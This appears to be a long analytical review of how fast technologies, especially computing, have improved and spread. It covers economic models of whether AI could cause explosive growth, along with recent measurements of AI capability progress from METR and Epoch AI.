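Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improved faster than computer chips, which improved by an estimated 36.5% a year. More than half of the 201 are in computing and communications, a category that contains only a tenth of the technologies.

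Singh and colleagues had performance records for only 30 technologies, so they estimated most of these rates from patent citations. Among the 30, the technologies that improved faster tended to have patents in central positions in the citation network, linking many earlier inventions to many later ones. Centrality predicts the rate of improvement well but not precisely, explaining about two thirds of the variation among the 30. The estimates for software are the least certain, because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods.

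The method also gives each technology one rate for the whole period, so it cannot detect acceleration. Singh and colleagues assume constant rates because earlier studies supported that assumption. They accept that a single product generation may follow an S-curve, but treat it as a short stretch of a longer exponential. Kurzweil expects each new S-curve to be steeper than the last, but the cost records show little sign of that outside computing.

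Even if each technology improves at a constant rate, technology as a whole could still accelerate if spending shifted towards those that improve fastest. Suppose computing improves by 40% a year and everything else by 5%. If computing is 5% of spending, the average improvement weighted by spending is 6.75% a year. If computing's share rises to 20%, the average rises to 12%. But this shift won't necessarily happen, because a product that keeps getting cheaper takes a smaller share of spending unless people buy much more of it.

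### Two centuries of computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced the cost of calculation from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He compared 253 devices, using addition speed for the early machines and standard sets of demanding tasks for modern ones.

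Almost all of that came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators helped office workers a good deal, and in a 1909 test by their manufacturer, one made a clerk six times as fast. But costs fell slowly until engineers turned to electronics. Using a statistical test, Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, give or take a few years.

The table continues his figures with those from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which measured processors instead of whole computers, so the two series are not exactly comparable.

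| Period | What they measured | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Calculators and clerks | more than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 |
| 2000–2005 | Ordinary processors | 1.5 |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | 3.4 |
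| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | 21 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | 3.7 |

Progress in computing clearly accelerated between the nineteenth century and the 1990s, mainly in two steps, around 1945 and 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slower period between them.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) asked in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* whether a smooth curve could describe such a history. They used six measures of data storage, transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and included only the record performance at each date. The data ruled out exponential growth at a constant rate for every measure. A hyperbola, which is the curve Roodman fitted to world output minus the random shocks, fit much better.

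Two exponentials joined at a break also fit the data. They scored slightly better than the hyperbolas on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for their extra parameter, but the differences were too small to show which fit was right. As with world output, the record shows that growth sped up but not whether it did so gradually. Nagy and his co-authors also calculated when each hyperbola would reach infinity, but considered the dates too uncertain to use.

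Evidence of a similar curve outside computing is scarce. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports superexponential progress in small arms over some 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. The pattern appears in a combined measure of performance but not in projectile energy alone. The researchers derived the form of the combined measure from the same historical data, so the smooth trend is less surprising than it would be if they had chosen the measure in advance.

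### What happened to chips

Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per unit of chip area. When this stopped working, heat limited processor speed, and manufacturers began putting several processing units, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that a program can divide into parts, but they help much less with a single long calculation.

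The halving time of 21 years for recent processors exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four tests, one of which times single tasks involving decimal numbers. On that test, computing became about 15% more expensive each year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of such chips. Without that test, the halving time is about eight years.

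Graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on, have kept improving much faster. Weighting the two kinds of chip by their shares of the power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers gives a halving time of about five years for 2015 to 2022. Coyle and Hampton emphasise that the cost of computing has continued to fall rapidly, and they date the slowdown to the mid-2010s. But their combined index fell only about half as fast from 2005 to 2015 as it did from 2000 to 2005.

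The hyperbolas of 2011 required doubling times to keep getting shorter. Doubling times for computing per dollar have instead become longer, even though the industry assigned far more researchers to chips. The total computing power devoted to AI could still grow quickly, because companies can buy more chips as well as better ones.

### Jumps of a hundred years

Technologies that usually improve steadily occasionally jump ahead. In its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched nearly forty technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than 100 years on at least one metric, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain jumps.

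Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example. The highest temperature at which one worked rose from about 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to about 35 in 1986, or 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 researchers found a material that worked at 93 degrees. At the old rate, the extra 58 degrees would have taken

58 / 0.41 = 141 years

and they took one, so the jump was worth 140 years.

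Explosives made a much larger jump. Chemists took about a thousand years to roughly triple the energy in a given weight of explosive, from gunpowder to the best materials of the 1940s. The Hiroshima bomb released about 2,000 times as much energy for its weight as those materials. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken nearly 7,000 years, since tripling seven times gives a factor of 2,187.

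These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The superconductor calculation assumes equal gains each year, while the explosives calculation assumes equal percentage gains. If we assume equal percentage gains for superconductors, the jump shrinks to about 34 years of earlier progress. If we assume equal yearly gains for explosives, the bomb represents about three million years. The bomb is far from ordinary progress under any reasonable assumption, but many smaller jumps could appear or disappear depending on which trend is assumed.

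AI Impacts also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results overstate how common jumps are. A jump in performance doesn't always transform the economy. The superconductors of 1987, for example, have found only limited commercial use.

### Bursts in electronic parts

Large jumps are rare, but smaller bursts may be the normal way for technology to improve. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they recorded the level that the top 1% of products reached each year, carrying forward the previous best if a year fell short. They counted a rise of at least 26% as a substantial advance.

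They found 63 bursts of such advances, and 49 lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. Under steady growth, it would have supplied a third.

Some of this pattern comes from the method. Tracking only the best level so far turns uneven data into steps, and a period chosen because it opens with a large gain will usually have its largest gain at the start. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that a gap in the records can also make several years of progress look like one. They chose the 29 capabilities by hand and have not yet compared their results with what the same method would show if progress were smooth.

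Bursts are compatible with the steady trends that Farmer and Lafond found, since irregular steps can follow a straight line over decades. But they make it hard to predict when the next step will come. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, the time since the last advance did not reliably predict the timing of the next. Adding twenty indicators of competition and of the products on sale to the history of the best products made forecasts worse.

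For a typical capability, only about 1.5% of the products listed in the catalogues came within 25% of the best level reached so far. Many buyers evidently don't need the best component, or would have to redesign their own products to use it.

### How long technologies take to spread

A technology affects the economy only when people use it, and adoption has usually taken decades. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

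Newer technologies probably do spread faster, but the data overstate the difference. The average adoption lag for a technology invented 20 years before the records end leaves out countries that take longer than 20 years to adopt it. Still, unlike railways, mobile phones reached nearly every country within a few decades.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first use a technology, but falling further behind in how widely they eventually use it. In the paper's model, these two changes explain 80% of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

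Companies can be slow to adopt a technology even when it needs little new equipment. Amazon began selling cloud computing to the public in 2006. Coyle and Hampton cite surveys showing that 53% of British businesses bought some cloud services in 2020, as did an average of 41% across the European Union in 2021. They argue that computing power no longer limits productivity, and that firms need to invest in skills and reorganise their work to benefit from it.

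Generative AI spread unusually fast at first. In August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, according to a survey reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to general commercial traffic. But generative AI was not yet part of most people's daily work, since only about one worker in nine used it every working day.

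### Fifty million users

A popular chart of how long technologies took to reach 50 million users makes the acceleration of adoption look far more dramatic. A common version gives 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. ChatGPT seems to have spread much faster than any of them, with an estimated 100 million users after two months.

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of starting dates. Radio's 38 years are counted from Marconi's experiments in the 1890s. Counting from the start of regular public broadcasting, around 1920, gives about 15 years. The internet's four years are counted from when the web became popular in the 1990s. If the chart started from the early technology, as it does for radio, it would count from 1969, when the network that became the internet began, and the figure would be more than 25 years. ChatGPT's two months would become two and a half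 years if the count began in 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to an earlier version of its language model.

A fixed number of users also becomes easier to reach as the world gets more populous. Fifty million people were about 2.5% of the world's population in 1930 and are about 0.6% today.

The largest difference is what people needed before they could start. Early radio listeners had to buy a receiver, and telephone companies had to run a wire to each house. ChatGPT's first users already had a computer or phone, an internet connection and often an account with a payment service. The two-month figure for ChatGPT therefore measures how quickly people can try a new website once others have spent decades building the equipment it runs on.

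A fairer comparison would measure how long a technology takes to spread from 10% to 50% of households or firms, which avoids the argument about when it was invented. It would still favour software over technologies that need new wires, factories or power stations.

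## From economic history to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Forecasters have used the history of growth to predict transformative AI in three ways. Some extend a curve that fits past output or population. Others treat transformative AI as a rare event and estimate its chances from how long comparable inventions took. Economists more often look for the cause of past acceleration and ask whether AI could bring it back.

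Extending a curve is the simplest method, and it produced Roodman's median date of 2047. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, shows why so many extrapolated curves give dates in the next few decades. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so another seems close. But growth is still about 3%, and if the intervals had kept shrinking at that rate, the third rise would have taken 39 years and growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

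### A base rate for AI

In a second report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

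Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, gives a simple answer. After N failures, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(N + 2). By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to 2036. But the rule would also have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd.

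Davidson replaces that 50% with a lower figure, which he bases on how long other ambitious technologies took. He favours a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which amounts to an even chance of success within 300 years. After N failures, this gives

chance of success next year = 1 / (300 + N)

For 2021 that is 1 in 364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

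so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 9%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

Counting tries in years ignores the growth of AI research. The estimate rises to 8% if each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a try, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system counts as one. Davidson combined the three versions, added a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

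After 70 years of failure, the yearly calculation now gives a lower chance of AGI, 2.6% for the ten years to 2036. The chance has fallen because six more years have passed without AGI, and the formula doesn't account for what AI learned to do in those years. Epoch AI listed this omission as a weakness in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) and thought it made the near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of 2022 were nowhere near AGI. It probably makes the estimates too low now.

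Davidson meant the result as a starting point to revise with other evidence. It supports the lasting conclusion that decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence against success soon. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% had to believe from the start that it would take many centuries.

### Restoring the feedback

Davidson's growth report looks for a cause instead. It takes the feedback between people and ideas that Kremer described and asks what AI would do to it. The argument has four steps:

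1. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and more ideas supported more people, so growth accelerated.
2. Falling birth rates broke this feedback in the leading economies from about 1880, and growth there soon stopped accelerating.
3. AI systems could do the work of people, including research, and a richer economy could build more of them.
4. More output would then bring more workers and more ideas again, so growth could accelerate again.

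The history in the first step is sound for the period since about 1500 and doubtful before that, but the conclusion depends on it less than one might expect. Davidson shows that models economists built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and likewise find that growth typically speeds up when capital can "self-replicate". Someone who thinks we know nothing about growth in the farming era could still accept the last two steps.

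The fall in birth rates fits the timing of the change to steady growth, but it is only one case, and economists knew about it when they built the models. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider the explanation persuasive but give some weight to rival accounts in which institutions drive growth. If those accounts are right, a larger workforce, human or artificial, may not be enough to accelerate growth.

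### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also tested whether AI workers could multiply fast enough. Their simplest model has no technical progress at all. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on ordinary capital and on AI workers. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 \* s^(10/7)

An economy that saves 20% of its output reaches that rate if an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. If it saves 40%, the threshold rises to about $40,000.

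They estimated the actual cost at roughly $15,000, by pricing a rough figure for the human brain's computing power at what AI chips cost in 2023. That only just meets the condition. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is also plausible, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, at around $100,000 for an industrial robot, and the rise in chip prices if everyone wanted AI workers at once. Those would raise the cost, while cheaper chips and better software would lower it. In 2023 all the computing hardware in the world could have run at most about 100 million such workers.

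Another difficulty is that AI workers would have to produce far more for the same number of people. When the human population doubles, by contrast, output can double without anyone getting richer, because there are twice as many people to feed and house. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over without new technology, provided there were enough natural resources.

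### When reinvestment pays for itself

If AI also speeds up research, the condition for accelerating growth is easier to meet. Suppose that

output = A \* K^b

where A is technology and K is everything the economy can build more of. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^b. In Jones's equation for research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and doubling research effort eventually makes technology 2^(1/β) times as good as it would otherwise have been. Doubling both therefore multiplies output by 2^(b + 1/β). If the exponent is above 1, each round of investment more than doubles output, which pays for an even larger round. Growth accelerates when

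b + 1/β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take 1/β to be 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues on American research. In today's economy, K is buildings and machines, and b is about a third. That makes 1/β + b about 0.65, so investment alone cannot keep growth accelerating. If AI could do all the work that people do, K would include the workforce. A second set of factories with a second set of workers should produce twice as much, so b would be close to 1 and 1/β + b would be about 1.32. Doubling all inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5.

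This leaves considerable room for error. Growth fails to accelerate only if b is below 0.68, which would require land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot multiply to account for about a third of production. Their share is much smaller now, but it could rise as everything else becomes abundant.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the argument to research alone. They expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI never improves itself and computing power stops growing.

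A century of progress at 1% a year makes technology 2.7 times as good, and doing it in ten years means growth of 10% a year. In Jones's equation, with β at 3, research effort would have to be ten times today's level at the start of the decade and about 200 times by the end. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a summary of the paper, puts the growth of human research capacity at about 5% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold increase would take more than a century. The number of AI models that the available computers can run has been growing 25-fold a year. Once AI contributed as much research as people do, growth at that pace would produce a 200-fold increase in under two years.

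The conclusion follows easily if AI can do everything researchers do, so most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### A condition without a date

The argument is that growth can become explosive if AI does nearly all human work cheaply, but we can't infer from economic history when that would happen. Davidson wrote his growth report to find out whether economics ruled out a colleague's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and about an 80% chance by 2100. He concluded that it did not. The dates came from the colleague's work on AI, so citing Davidson's report as independent support for them would be circular.

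Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Experts in a survey that Davidson cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned AI.

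### Weak links

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that AI may do most work long before it does all of it, and that the remaining tasks could hold back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop this objection in the most detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, where they call such tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal stiffened in the cold, a failure that improving every other part would not have prevented.

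How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible, just as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

Suppose that AI does some set of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If those tasks account for a given share of GDP and the elasticity is E, total output is multiplied by

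(1 / (1 - share))^(E / (1 - E))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the economy about 2% richer. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be less than 1%.

The table repeats the calculation for larger shares. In the last column, the other tasks no longer stay the same, because the people and equipment freed by automation are assumed to move to them and do them equally well.

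| Tasks that become free | Share of GDP | Output multiplied by (E = 0.5) | Output multiplied by (E = 0.3) | E = 0.3, freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Half of all labour | 33% | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |

Half of all labour is a rough stand-in for the work people can do on a computer. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, highlights the 19% gain as a finding of the essay Jones published in that journal this summer. The gain is small partly because the calculation assumes that replaced workers stay idle. If they could all switch to other work without any loss of skill, the gain would be nearly 80%. That assumption is too optimistic, and the actual gain would probably be between the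 two figures.

Erdil and Besiroglu do let resources move between tasks, which is one reason they use similar equations but reach such a different conclusion. In their example, people still do 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, yet output rises 100-fold. This is a one-time gain, so its effect on growth depends on how long automation takes. Growth would average 58% a year if the gain were spread over ten years, but less than 10% if it were spread over fifty.

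The evidence favours a fairly low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey whose estimates average 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, which Jones and Tonetti argue should be easier than substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Computers provide a more direct check. Chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

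### Freezing automation in 1950

To estimate how much automation has mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti imagined that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. They found that 87% of later growth in American TFP, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year, would have disappeared.

The loss is so large because of weak links. In the private economy, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed fixed, their output would have become so plentiful that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. Growth continued because machines kept taking over more tasks.

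The 87% depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. It also depends on how many tasks machines took over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. By its answers, the automated share rose from 33% of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, but Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

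### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. Under one set of assumptions, AI continues the pattern of automation in the private economy since 1950. Under the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing.

In their March 2026 draft, continuing the past pattern raises growth in income per person from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. If every industry behaves like computer manufacturing, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

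The model explodes if the feedback between automation and research is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of its strength:

strength = (0.5% + 1.43 \* automation rate) / 3%

The strength equals (0.5% + 1.43 × the automation rate) / 3%. The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's own rate of improvement, 1.43 comes from the elasticity, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. A strength above 1 means an explosion. The strength is about 2 at computer manufacturing's automation rate of 4% a year and just under 1 at the private economy's rate of 1.7%.

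The dividing line is an automation rate of 1.75%. A difference of 0.05 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in ChatGPT's judgments about which tasks people did in 1950, so we cannot tell from the historical data which side of the line the economy is on. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 would also put the private economy well over the line. Even below the line, growth in the slower simulation would eventually reach 19% a year, close to the usual definition of explosive growth. But that assumes the population grows by 1% a year forever. If the population were constant, economic growth would eventually fade away.

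The results have also changed between versions. In February, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, automation explained about half of past growth, and explosive growth was at least 75 years away. In May, Jones presented slides with a newer run in which growth is slightly higher when AI continues the past pattern and much higher when every industry behaves like computing:

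| Year | March draft, computing everywhere | May slides, computing everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

American incomes have grown much more slowly than 4% a year since 2020, so the fast simulation shows what could happen if the economy broke with the past rather than continued on its recent path. It is also the more surprising of the two simulations, given that it comes from economists known for stressing bottlenecks. Growth of 13% in 2040 would be more than six times the American average since 1870.

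### Disputes over speed and structure

Some critics think even this is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will do ordinary physical work as well as people. The post's estimate is around 2030, while the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. Once no essential task needs a person, the low elasticity matters much less, and other limits, such as energy, constrain growth.

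The post is right that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Its case for robots by 2030 is weaker because it rests largely on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that could need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

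The model's structure is also open to question. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the model improves all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. It also assumes that AI leaves the process of discovery unchanged. These are good objections, but Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a model.

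Others have built models that include some of them. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from data, and data from one task can help to automate another. If all tasks are connected in this way, machines eventually take them all over, and growth explodes at a finite date even when the elasticity is low. Before then, a few industries may be highly automated while people still do most of the work elsewhere. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a singularity can occur despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

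Governments could also create weak links on purpose, for example by requiring human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for avoiding it would be enormous. They cite England's bans on skilled workers emigrating and on exporting industrial machines. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. The comparison has limits, since England was trying to stop other countries from using machines, and a government has more control over its own hospitals. If essential tasks remained off limits to AI permanently, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that growth would eventually slow down, however capable AI became.

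### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, economic statistics should already show some signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for these signs. His central question, again one of elasticity, was whether information technology can replace other inputs or only complements them. If it can replace them, growth in productivity and wages should accelerate, capital should take a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity would come after 2100.

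The capital-share test gives a stronger result on newer data. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, after half a century with little change. Even at that pace, it would take almost 150 years to reach 100%, the level that corresponds to full automation in their model. Capital's share can rise for reasons other than automation, such as weaker competition between companies.

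Productivity growth still counts against a singularity, since American TFP grew more slowly after 2003 than in the 1990s. The result for information technology depends on the measure. Computing equipment's share of income has fallen since 2000, which also counts against a singularity, but the figures stop before most of the current spending on AI data centres. This result is the most likely to change soon, but higher spending alone would not change it. The equipment would have to earn a larger share of income once companies have bought it.

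Such tests could give some warning of a fast transition but very little of a slow one. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or only 97% of them.

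## AI's own rate of progress, and what the economy shows so far

Economic statistics would give little warning of a slow transition, so forecasters also watch AI itself. If AI can speed up research, the effect should appear first in AI research, because the companies that build AI systems also use them heavily. Measures of AI capability show faster progress since 2024, and probably faster still since late 2025, but American productivity has shown no similar acceleration so far.

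### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

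GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take a person, and AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

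In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and tested 14 models on the new set.

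| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, so growth has sped up. Progress over the same years looks faster with the new tasks because they lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, not because of further acceleration. After METR corrected an error in March, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with a margin from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

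The measure now has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert adds that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, and that the newest models had no published time horizon as of October. The series therefore provides little evidence about whether progress has sped up since late 2025.

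A system that succeeded at least half the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level at some finite date, the doubling time of its time horizon must shrink along the way, even if the underlying improvement is steady. An upward bend in the time-horizon curve is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than an upward bend in output would be.

### A change of pace in 2024

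The research group Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A one-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor anywhere on the scale, so a steady rise in the index is comparable to exponential growth.

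Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks using its scores as feedback.

The slower early rate is an average over very uneven progress. In Epoch AI's published scores, the best model rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months, the best score rose by less than 2 points. It then climbed to 154 by November 2025, at about 17 points a year. Much of the apparent acceleration is therefore a recovery from one slow year. Even this interpretation is uncertain, because GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 115 to 133.

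Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It fits eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the early part of each data series and checks how well each one predicts the following six months. It finds acceleration in the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A sudden jump in the rate of progress is as hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration here as it was for world output, and the AI data cover four years, compared with twelve thousand for output.

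A fourth series, built from unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly on similar tasks. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to grade.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

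The best evidence on the past year comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

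The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

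The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in public models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with no other change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

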